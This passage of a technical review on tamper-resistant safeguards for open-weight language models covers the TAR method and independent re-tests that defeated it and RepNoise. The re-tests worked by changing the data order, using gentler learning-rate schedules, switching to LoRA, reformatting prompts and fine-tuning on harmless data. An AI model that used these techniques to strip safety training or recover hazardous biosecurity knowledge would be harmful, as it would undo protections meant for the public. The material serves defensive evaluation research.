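The sum uses the first-order approximation at every measuring point. The bound on the approximation's error grows with the number of attack steps, so the gradients should be most accurate early in the attack and least accurate at step 64.

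Measuring during the attack also saves a lot of compute. The weights after 20 steps of a 64-step attack are the same as those from a 20-step attack, so one run replaces a series of shorter attacks. Running sixteen separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps of fine-tuning instead of 64. But the sixteen measurements are strongly correlated because they all come from the same attack.

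The attacks use 80% of the hazardous-subject text, and the defender tests the attacked model on the other 20%. An earlier study of first-order meta-learning found worse results without this separation. The separation also fits the defender's aim, which is for the attacked model to still lack knowledge of the subject in general, not only of the passages used in the attack.

For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attacks. Two fine-tune on passages about cellular biology from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Two use a biology dataset from a project named Camel AI. The last two begin with harmless text and switch to the cellular-biology passages after about two thirds of the steps on average. Within each pair, one attack has a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the other 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the simulated attacks cover only a narrow range. All six use AdamW, a standard adaptive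 optimiser, with batches of 64 texts, and train every weight in the model instead of using LoRA.

The retain loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The first part is next-token prediction on harmless text. The second penalises the model if its hidden states on that text drift from those of a reference model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this penalty helped keep general accuracy high. Their formula uses the model after Random Mapping as the reference, while their pseudocode uses the original Llama-3. Someone rebuilding the method would have to choose between them, because using the original Llama-3 would also pull the model towards undoing any harm Random Mapping did to its general ability.

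### Choosing what the defender measures

The obvious candidate for $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the attacker's own loss with a minus sign, as in MLAC. The attacker minimises cross-entropy, which for each token is

$$-\log p(\text{correct token}),$$

and the defender would try to push it up. This failed on Llama-3 for two reasons.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. It is $\log 128{,}256\approx 11.76$ for a model that spreads its probability evenly over Llama-3's 128,256 tokens, and rises to about 23 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten billion. The defender can therefore keep increasing the attacked model's cross-entropy long after the model has become useless, which can make training diverge.

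The other problem concerns timing. Tamirisa and colleagues observed that the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. This defence is nearly worthless, because the attacker only has to keep fine-tuning. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which helps to explain why training would settle there. If an attack has a cross-entropy of 23 near the start and 0.5 near the end, the average is about 11.75. The defender's score is then the same as for a model whose predictions stay at chance throughout, even though the attacker ends up with a model that predicts the material very well.

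Capping the loss at 11.76 removes the reward for raising it further. But the capped version that Tamirisa and colleagues compared with their own still affected only the beginning of the attack, so the lack of a cap cannot be the full explanation. Their main argument for a different loss is that it worked better.

The loss they chose is negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, whatever the correct token happens to be:

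$$H(p)=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v,\qquad L_{\text{TR}}=-H.$$

Entropy reaches its maximum, again 11.76, only when all tokens are equally likely. If the attacked model is still at that maximum, its cross-entropy is 11.76 on every token and the attack has achieved nothing. High cross-entropy is a weaker guarantee, because a model can also reach it by putting high probability on wrong answers. MLAC's linear correction dealt with this problem for two labels, and maximising entropy avoids it for a full vocabulary without any correction. Tamirisa and colleagues aim to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value" instead of raising only its starting point. By the end of training, the entropy was high at all 64 steps.

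The effect also lasted longer than the simulated attacks. In one test, the researchers attacked the biosecurity model for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The model's entropy stayed near the maximum for about the first 200 steps. The attacker's cross-entropy then levelled off and never fell below 7, equivalent to a probability of roughly one in 1,100 for the correct token. A model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate attacks, recovered in under 20 steps of the same attack.

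The TAR model's loss has a plateau where the attack stops making progress. The earlier one-parameter example, in which the defence had failed by step 500, would not have predicted this because its loss is quadratic and has no plateau. How long the plateau lasts is less certain. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found that the outcome at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues have since confirmed this, while reporting a consistent plateau up to step 500.

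### Twenty-six attacks on the biosecurity model

The main test consisted of 26 attacks of 500 steps each, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. The researchers varied the text, optimiser, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and ran each attack three times with different random seeds. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but left out the subjects related to the hazardous one.

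| Biosecurity model | General accuracy before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Max Entropy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Before any attack, TAR's WMDP score is only slightly better than those of the ordinary unlearning methods. After attacks, the others return to more than 60%, while TAR averages 35.2%. The most informative comparison is with Max Entropy, which also trains the model towards maximum entropy on hazardous-subject text, but only at the released weights, with no simulated attack. Its score returned to 65.8%, so the entropy loss does little for tamper resistance unless the defender computes it on an attacked copy.

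The average of 35.2% describes hardly any individual attack, though. Tamirisa and colleagues also published the score after each of the 26, and these fall into two well-separated groups:

| Attack on the biosecurity models | Number of attacks | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW on cellular-biology text, learning rates as in training | 8 | 24–28% | 55–65% |
| Schedule-free AdamW or plain gradient descent with momentum | 4 | 24–28% | 64–70% |
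| Harmless biology text only | 2 | 24% | 60–68% |
| Hazardous-subject text unseen in training | 2 | 24% | 70–71% |
| Mix of harmless and hazardous-subject text | 2 | 28–30% | 54–66% |
| Adadelta, another adaptive optimiser | 2 | 43–44% | 58–68% |
| Learning rate that falls and restarts | 2 | 52–53% | 64–65% |
| Learning rate a tenth of the lowest in training | 2 | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| LoRA | 2 | 62–68% | 69–70% |

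After 18 of the attacks, the TAR model scored between 24% and 30%, averaging about 25.5%. After the other eight, it averaged about 55%. The most successful attack, which used LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, raised the score to 68%, recovering around 95% of the undefended model's margin over random guessing.

TAR's most impressive success is its resistance to fine-tuning on the biosecurity collection that accompanies WMDP. TAR had never trained against this text, yet the score stayed at 24%. Its protection evidently extends from general cellular biology to material closer to the hazard. It also extends to two optimisers it had not trained against and to different batch sizes.

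TAR's failures nearly all involve how the attacker updates the weights. LoRA trains only the matrices it adds, and the low learning rate makes the same kind of change as the simulated attacks but in much smaller steps. The restarting schedule repeatedly lowers the learning rate and then resets it, so it may succeed for the same reason as the constant low rate, though no experiment tested this. TAR seems to disrupt fine-tuning only when the steps are about as large as those it was trained against.

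Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, writing that robustness varied for LoRA and for some learning rates outside the trained distribution. But they also describe the scores as near chance for "nearly all attacks", which is a generous description of 18 out of 26. The average also depends on how many variants of each attack they included. It would have been higher with ten more variants of LoRA and lower with ten more batch sizes. LoRA is a realistic choice for an attacker, since people with limited hardware prefer it because it takes much less memory than training every weight.

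The highest scores after attack were lower for the other two subjects, where the researchers ran 24 attacks each because they had no equally good unseen text. The chemical-security model averaged 27.1% after attack, against 47.8% for the undefended model, and no attack raised it above about 38%. The cybersecurity model averaged 28.6%, against 46.4% for the undefended model, and its highest score was about 36%. LoRA again produced or equalled the highest score in both subjects. The undefended model knew less about these subjects, so there was less knowledge to recover.

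### What the simulated attack contributes

Several ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) show how much of the result depends on the inner adversary.

| Biosecurity version | General accuracy before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
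| Both (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The two stages have almost entirely separate effects. Random Mapping lowers the score before an attack but barely changes the average score afterwards. Adversarial training provides nearly all of the tamper resistance.

In the middle row, fine-tuning on biology text oddly made the model worse at biology. Without Random Mapping, the released model scored 47.3% on biosecurity questions before the attack and 35.5% after it. This fits a limitation reported in the paper. Wherever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low, whereas many of the other defences left general accuracy high. The likeliest interpretation is that TAR makes ordinary fine-tuning destructive. The released weights still hold at least some of the knowledge, but an attacker who fine-tunes in the usual way damages the model before recovering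 that knowledge. An attacker who uses a different method, such as LoRA, can avoid the damage and recover most of it.

Under the threat model this is a good defence, because the attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly argue that preserving general ability after tampering is the attacker's problem. But a score of 24% then shows that this particular attack produced a broken model, which is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that still works and has only lost its knowledge of biology.

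The length of the simulated attack also affects robustness. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps on unseen hazardous-subject text. With every increase, the attacker's loss plateaued at a higher level and stayed there longer. MLAC had shown the same tendency between 4 and 16 steps. Within this range, a defender can make the model more robust by using more compute. The researchers stopped at 64 steps to keep the compute manageable, and did not find a length beyond which more steps stopped helping.

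The final ablation concerns the variety of attacks. Early versions of TAR simulated only attacks that trained on hazardous-subject text throughout, and mixing in harmless text broke the defence. The researchers therefore added the two simulated attacks that start with harmless text.

| Simulated attacks in training | Average over all 26 test attacks | Average over the 2 mixed-text test attacks |
|---|---|---|
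| Without the mixed-text attacks | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With the mixed-text attacks | 35.2% | 29.7% |

Adding one new kind of simulated attack to training halved the score of the corresponding test attack and also lowered the scores of other attacks. Only 2 of the 26 test attacks use mixed text, so the drop in their scores explains about 2 points of the 9.7-point fall in the average. The other 24 must have dropped by about 8 points on average. According to the appendix, the test version reversed the order used in training, with 200 steps on hazardous-subject text followed by 300 on harmless text, although the tables label both versions as starting with harmless text. If the appendix is right, the benefit did not depend on training against the exact sequence used in the test.

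Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that later work could fix the weakness to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates by simulating them too. That is plausible, but they did not try it. The ablation also shows the limits of testing one's own defence. If the researchers had tested TAR with only the simpler attacks, before they thought of mixing in harmless text, it would have looked considerably stronger than it was. They added some of the 26 attacks after finding that these broke intermediate versions, so the final set partly consists of attacks they had already strengthened TAR against. Someone who downloads the model may well come up with an attack that nobody has defended against yet.

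### MLAC and SOPHON on a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama-3, which gives a rough idea of how much TAR's changes matter. MLAC-AR negates the cross-entropy of a simulated fine-tuning attack. It diverged under a range of settings until they capped the loss at the maximum entropy. SOPHON-AR uses the alternating updates and replacement loss that Deng and colleagues developed for image models.

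| Subject | Method | General accuracy before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | MLAC-AR | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | MLAC-AR | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
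| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

SOPHON-AR beats TAR on biosecurity and chemical security in the last column, but this is because the model has lost all its abilities and has no hazardous ones left to recover. Its general accuracy is 23% to 27% on a four-choice exam, about what random guessing would score. The researchers tuned SOPHON-AR heavily but never got a usable model from it.

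MLAC-AR did produce working models, and they resisted attack better than models trained with plain unlearning. On biosecurity, their average score after attack was 50.6%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. So simulating the attack helps even with an inferior loss. But MLAC-AR lost more general accuracy than TAR on every subject and ended with a higher hazardous score each time. These comparisons may favor TAR, because its developers also adapted and tuned the older methods.

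### What the protection costs

TAR's largest drawback is that it reduces general ability. The biosecurity model fell from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, the chemical-security model from 68.2% to 56.5% and the cybersecurity model from 68.2% to 60.7%, an average loss of 10.6 points. Guessing yields 25%, so the biosecurity model lost about 30% of its score above chance. This loss would affect every user of a protected model, and the model would be protected in only one of the three subjects, because Tamirisa and colleagues did not train one protected in all three.

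The weight on the tamper-resistance loss partly controls the tradeoff between general accuracy and protection against fine-tuning. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$, MMLU accuracy was 62.5% and the WMDP score after attack averaged 39.9%. Raising the weight to 4, the value in the main results, lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.8 points to 54.7% and the WMDP score by 4.7 points to 35.2%. Many developers would probably prefer the lower weight. MMLU accuracy at that weight was also higher than after Random Mapping alone (59.7%), so the second stage of training can repair some of the harm from the first.

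Ordinary users also need to fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by training two protected models on economics texts. The biosecurity model's accuracy on high-school economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the chemical-security model's rose from 58.6% to 62.8%. Their scores on the hazardous subjects changed little, from 28.1% to 30.1% for the biosecurity model and from 28.4% to 27.5% for the chemical-security model.

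The result is encouraging, but the harmless fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks. At that same rate, fine-tuning on biology text brought the biosecurity score back to about 60%. Harmless fine-tuning therefore worked where the defence is weak, and it is still unknown whether it would work at 2 × 10⁻⁵, where the defence is strong. The researchers warn that users must keep hazardous-subject material out of their data or the model may perform badly. That could be difficult for a biology company, since the simulated attacks used ordinary passages on cellular biology.

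The defender needs much more computation than the attacker. TAR runs 64 inner steps in each of 750 rounds, for a total of 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. That is equivalent to 96 attacks of 500 steps each, before counting the gradients for the outer loop. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in their code repository, *tamper-resistance*, they recommend at least that much hardware for models of this size.

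Memory is the tighter constraint. Each simulated attack needs a new optimiser, which stores extra numbers for every weight, and the outer loop's optimiser has to be kept as well. Tamirisa and colleagues move the outer optimiser to the computer's main memory during the attack. They also compute each gradient as soon as the attack reaches a measuring point and add it to a running total, because storing the intermediate results for every point until the end would take more memory than they had. These measures made it feasible to train a model with eight billion weights, but they list larger models as an unsolved computational problem.

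### The refusal version

For refusal, the defender has no reason to want a confused model. The attacked model should still decline harmful requests in clear language, so maximum entropy would be the wrong target. Tamirisa and colleagues used a preference loss instead, from a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares two responses to the same request, here a refusal $y_r$ and a harmful answer $y_h$:

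$$L_{\text{TR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_z(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}-\log\frac{p_z(y_h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h)}\right]\right).$$

$p_z$ is the probability the attacked model gives to a response, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low if the refusal is more probable relative to the harmful answer under the attacked model than under the original. Each simulated attack trains the model for 64 steps, at one of three learning rates, on the worse-rated responses in a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic. TAR runs only 100 outer rounds, followed by 100 steps of ordinary training to restore some conversational quality.

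In the test, five attacks fine-tuned the model on ToxicDPO, a set of 541 conversations in which the assistant follows harmful instructions. The researchers then measured the attack success rate on jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark for automated attacks on chat models, and conversational ability on MT-Bench, where a language model scores responses out of ten.

| Model | MT-Bench before attack | ASR before attack | ASR after attack (average) |
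|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR lowered the ASR after attack from 72.5% to 63.9%. This was the lowest rate among the three defences compared, two of which were built on other base models, but the attacked model still answered almost two thirds of the harmful requests. Conversational quality dropped by 1.8 points. Before any attack, the protected model complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as the ordinary one, 31.4% against 14.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritise this number and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. Representation Rerouting, which trains the model's internal response to harmful requests away from its original direction, would be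 a candidate because it was by far the safest of the three before the attacks, though it was the least safe after them.

The test attacks were not especially demanding either. Ten passes through 541 conversations take about 170 steps at a batch size of 32, or 340 at the smaller batch size used in one attack. All five attacks trained the full set of weights instead of using LoRA, the most effective method against the biosecurity model.

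By the end of training, the model preferred refusals to harmful answers almost every time at each of the 64 steps of the simulated attacks. A weak training signal therefore does not seem to explain why the ASR after a real attack fell by less than nine points. One possible reason is that the simulated attacks and the test attacks used different conversations. Another is that a model can rank a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer when asked.

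## Independent re-tests of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues designed both TAR and the attacks that tested it. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published an independent test of TAR and one other defence. They attacked the protected models that the developers had released, using only fine-tuning, as the original papers had. They kept the original settings as far as they could and usually changed one detail at a time. Often a single change was enough to break the defence.

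For TAR they used the biosecurity version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They left out the refusal version because its developers had reported only a small effect. The other defence was Representation Noising, or RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024 and applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat. RepNoise is a defence against training a model to answer harmful questions, and it does not simulate an attacker. It minimises

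$$L(\theta;D_{\text{retain}})-\alpha\,L(\theta;D_{\text{harmful}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_\theta(x)\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual next-token loss. The first term keeps the model useful on harmless text, and the second makes it worse at predicting harmful answers. The last term measures how far the model's activations $z$ on harmful text are from random noise, so minimising it makes them look like noise. The hope is that an attacker then finds nothing in those activations to build on.

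Rosati and colleagues reported that a model protected with RepNoise still refused over 90% of test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they warned that high learning rates could break the protection. RepNoise did much worse when Tamirisa and colleagues tested it with their own attacks, with an average attack success rate of 74.5%.

### The same attacks in a different order

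For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues reused the released model, the attack code, the data, the learning rates and the classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. They changed only the order of the attack's examples. The original code always used the same order, and the attacked model always wrote its most probable next token, so every repeat gave the same result. They tried five random orders and got a range of scores that included the published ones, so the original result was reproducible. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2 after the same attack.

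Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR by repeating three of the 1,000-step attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues, its developers, had run. They ran each attack five times. Before the attacks, the protected model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions was near 25%. In the original results, two of the attacks left accuracy at that level and the third raised it to about 45%. In the reruns, the highest-scoring run of each attack passed 60%, compared with 71.1% for Llama-3 without a defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had turned on data shuffling in their code, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the software could turn it off or override the random seed. An attack repeated with a new seed might therefore have used the training data in the same order.

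The fine-tuning code also affected the results. Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own code with the Hugging Face trainer, a widely used tool that has been debugged over the years. The attacks on RepNoise became more consistent, and the protected model ended up as harmful as the unprotected one. The original code had computed the attacker's loss on every token, including the filler tokens that make all examples in a batch equally long. This probably weakened the attack, because part of the training went into predicting filler.

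RepNoise's test data was also flawed, because about three quarters of the questions (75.3%) appeared in the data used to train and attack the defence. Qi and colleagues built a new test of 699 questions that did not overlap with that data, and found no significant difference between RepNoise and ordinary Llama-2 after an attack. The standard trainer again made attacks on TAR steadier and generally more successful.

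### Why TAR depends on the first few steps

Some of the repeated attacks on TAR failed, so the defence does sometimes obstruct fine-tuning. To find out how, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and gradient size during the failed runs. In the first few steps, the gradients became extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that the large gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. AdamW rescales every gradient before using it, so step size depends less on gradient size than in plain gradient descent, but the explanation fits what they found next.

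They changed only the learning-rate schedule, so that the attack began more gently and tapered off towards the end. The spike in the attacker's loss largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Across repeated runs, this attack recovered most of the biosecurity score with no more computation than the original attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that an attack with a constant low learning rate could succeed. The new schedule departed less from their tests because it kept the same peak learning rate.

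The result casts doubt on TAR's choice of loss. The entropy loss was meant to make the model disrupt the whole attack rather than only the first few steps, and it did keep entropy high at all 64 simulated steps. But the outer loop measures the model only along the paths of its simulated attacks, and an attack with smaller early steps takes a different path. Once an attacker gets through the first few steps safely, the high plateau that TAR's developers measured no longer holds.

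### Whether the knowledge was still there

TAR's developers released two biosecurity models. Qi and colleagues recovered part of the suppressed knowledge in the first without any fine-tuning, by changing the format of the WMDP questions. The standard test gives the model the bare question and checks which of the four answer letters has the highest probability. Qi and colleagues added a token that marks the start of a text, Llama-3's usual chat formatting, or both.

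| Biosecurity score, no fine-tuning | Bare question | With start token | With chat formatting | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 71.1% | 73.2% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| TAR, first release | 24.0% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| TAR, second release | 28.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 25.1% |

On bare questions, the first TAR model scores 47 points below the undefended one. With both additions, the gap is only 15 points, partly because the undefended model does worse in that format. Chat formatting makes a model reply in sentences, so its most probable first token is a poor guide to its answer. When Qi and colleagues let the first TAR model write full replies and had people or GPT-4o identify the letter it chose, it got more than 45% right. A developer relying on the standard test would have concluded that this model knew almost nothing about the subject.

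The second release doesn't have this weakness. In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced that they had found contamination in the harmless data used to preserve the model's general ability. According to Qi and colleagues, this data contained many biology examples, so part of the training had been preserving knowledge of the subject that TAR was meant to suppress. Tamirisa and colleagues removed these examples and trained a new model, which scored near chance in every format. Qi and colleagues ran the fine-tuning attacks described above on this new model.

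They then tested whether the second model still had the knowledge. They reasoned that if training has removed information from a model, further training on text without that information cannot bring it back. They fine-tuned the model only on the harmless biology passages from TAR's retain data. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried an attack with harmless biology text, and the score had stayed at 24%. With the gentler schedule, the score largely recovered. This run took nearly three times as much computation as the comparable attack with hazardous-subject text.

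The 42,426 biology passages could well teach some of the bioweapons-adjacent expert knowledge that WMDP tests, even though Qi and colleagues describe the passages as irrelevant to bioweapons. The experiment also doesn't separate the training information from the test information as carefully as Deeb and Roger did in their relearning test.

In some runs reported in the appendix, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity. Biology text contains almost no information about malware, so the fine-tuning must have restored access to cybersecurity knowledge the model already had. This model's TAR training did not target cybersecurity, so the low score there looks like general damage that ordinary fine-tuning repaired. Some of the biology score probably recovered in the same way.

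Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by RepNoise on just 100 examples, none of which contained a harmful question or answer, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. This happened with two different sets of 100 examples, using an amount of compute within the range of the original attacks. The harmless examples could not have contained the answers to hundreds of harmful questions, so RepNoise had left that information in the weights.

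### Damage that a multiple-choice exam misses

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used MMLU to measure how much TAR reduced the models' general capabilities. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on the released models, before any attack. Each figure below is the better result from two prompt formats.

| Test | No defence | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
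| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of ten) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

On MMLU, a model only has to give the correct one of four letters the highest probability, which it can do even if it can't write a correct paragraph. The school mathematics test requires a written solution, and the TAR models often produced strings of unrelated words and code fragments instead, getting almost no answers right. The second release was also very sensitive to format, and solved none of the programming problems when the prompt included the start token.

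The damage was especially clear in ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues put together 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the models' answers by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the text. Higher perplexity means less natural text. The undefended model's answers scored 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. Cleaning the retain data had made the suppression more thorough, but the second model often answered basic biology questions with gibberish.

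The last two rows of the table show that both TAR models answered more harmful requests than the original Llama-3 did, presumably because the new training had weakened some of the old refusal training. A developer who released the second model would have gained some protection on biosecurity but made the model easier to misuse for other things, even without fine-tuning.

### A smaller claim in the current paper

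In an earlier version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported tests against 28 attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps by default and for 5,000 in some cases. They wrote that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps on text not used in its training. In the current version, they report 26 attacks of 500 steps each and claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning.

The biosecurity model's scores also changed. In the earlier version, it scored 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% on average after them. In the current version, it scores 28.1% and 35.2%. The two scores before attack match Qi and colleagues' measurements of the first and second releases, so the current results evidently come from the retrained model. The average after attack rose even though the attacks became shorter. RMU's average also rose, from 57.7% to 64.9%, so the newer set of attacks was probably more effective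 overall.

The repository's update notes mention only the contaminated data and the new model, not the reason for the smaller claim. The paper's introduction and threat model state the new limits without comparing them to the old ones. Tamirisa and colleagues later reported a plateau up to step 500, which fits the new limit but does not show why they changed the claim.

### TamperBench and TamperTest

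Qi and colleagues examined two defences by hand, and their results are hard to compare with tests of other models. Two projects from 2026 try to standardise such tests. *TamperBench* combines attacks, defences and measures of safety and usefulness in one framework. Its developers ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and searched over attack settings separately for each pair of model and attack. The defences that developers build in before release largely failed. TAR belongs to this category, but the headline result covers the category as a whole and does not rank TAR within it. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of prompt used to get around refusals.

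Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, did test TAR directly. They wanted a measure that covers the whole attack, because a defence that holds for 400 steps is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same place. At each step $t$ they multiply safety by capability, then add up the products over the attack:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

$S$ is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and $C$ is its average accuracy on three general exams. They ran 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning, using four attacks adapted from the TAR paper, and tested the model every 100 steps. The published values of this tamper resistance integral (TRI) lie between 0 and 1, so the integral is evidently divided by the length of the attack.

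| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, no added defence | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with Representation Rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last of the eleven models tested. (The text of the paper gives its score as 0.161 instead of 0.145, which would still put it last.) Latent adversarial training, a relative of TAR that simulates small disturbances to the activations instead of fine-tuning, scored about the same as the undefended model. Each exam had only 100 questions, so a difference of 0.005 is not meaningful.

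TAR ranked low entirely because of its capability score. Averaged over the attack, its safety was 0.917 and its capability was 0.144. Random guessing on four-choice questions would get a quarter of them right, for a safety of 0.75, but the TAR model got only about 8% right. Its capability was also below what guessing would normally achieve. The most likely reason for both results is that the model often gave no readable answer, which would agree with the gibberish that Qi and colleagues found. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR sacrifices a working model for safety.

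The integral is a poor guide to tamper resistance in some cases. Suppose an undefended model scores 70% on both the biosecurity questions and the general exams. Its product is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, nearly the same as the 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 of a broken model that guesses every answer. The integral also overrates a small model that never learned much biology, because its $S$ stays high throughout the attack even if it has no tamper resistance. This may be why Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than the 4B version.

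There is also disagreement about what should count as success. Under TAR's threat model, an attack that leaves the model useless has failed, whereas the integral counts that outcome against the defence. Both views are reasonable, but they concern different moments. Low capability before the attack harms every user, while low capability afterwards harms the attacker. A single number that combines the two cannot show which one the defence caused.

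### Rules for a fair test

Repeated runs are the cheapest improvement, and Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for the defence instead of the average. It takes more runs than one might expect. If an attack fails $n$ times in a row, the highest chance of success per run that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an attack fails in all three runs, the number of seeds in TAR's own tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 63%. The bound is 45% after five failures and 14% after twenty. An attacker can repeat a run until it works, so a defence that stops four runs in five only multiplies the compute an attack needs by about five on average. That might still be worth having, but a developer should describe the defence as making the attack take more compute, not as preventing it.

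A tester should also search over attack settings and use well-tested software, since a defence can look strong because the attack was badly tuned. *Self-Destructing Models* did this on a small scale in 2022. An automatic search may still miss the right setting. Qi and colleagues found theirs by working out how TAR disrupted training and designing an attack around it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and someone who has read the paper can be expected to try one.

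Every attack should also be run on an undefended control, which is the same base model in the same prompt format. The control shows whether the attack works at all and how much of a low score is due to the format. Dahlgren and Muhamed compared defences built on Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1, so differences between the base models could explain part of their results, but hardly a gap as large as TAR's.

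Results should report capability alongside safety, measured before and after the attack. At least some of the tests should require written answers, because MMLU scores alone did not reveal most of the damage TAR caused. If a developer claims that a model has unlearned something, testing should include other prompt formats and fine-tuning on unrelated data, since either can bring back knowledge that a low score suggested was gone.

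The developer should state which attacks the defence is meant to stop. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and does not cover other tools or longer attempts. A similar claim about TAR would have to specify the learning rates, schedules and number of steps, and exclude LoRA. It would also have to be limited to fine-tuning, because TAR's inner adversary never simulates attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The 2026 study *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run an open-weight model themselves may not need to change its weights at all.

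## Cheaper inner adversaries

TAR simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning for every update to the released weights. Several other defences replace this simulation with an attack that takes one or two extra passes through the model to compute, where a pass means calculating the loss and its gradient once. Some allow the adversary a small, bounded change to the activations or weights. Others simulate a single harmful training step, and AntiDote trains a second network to produce the attack.

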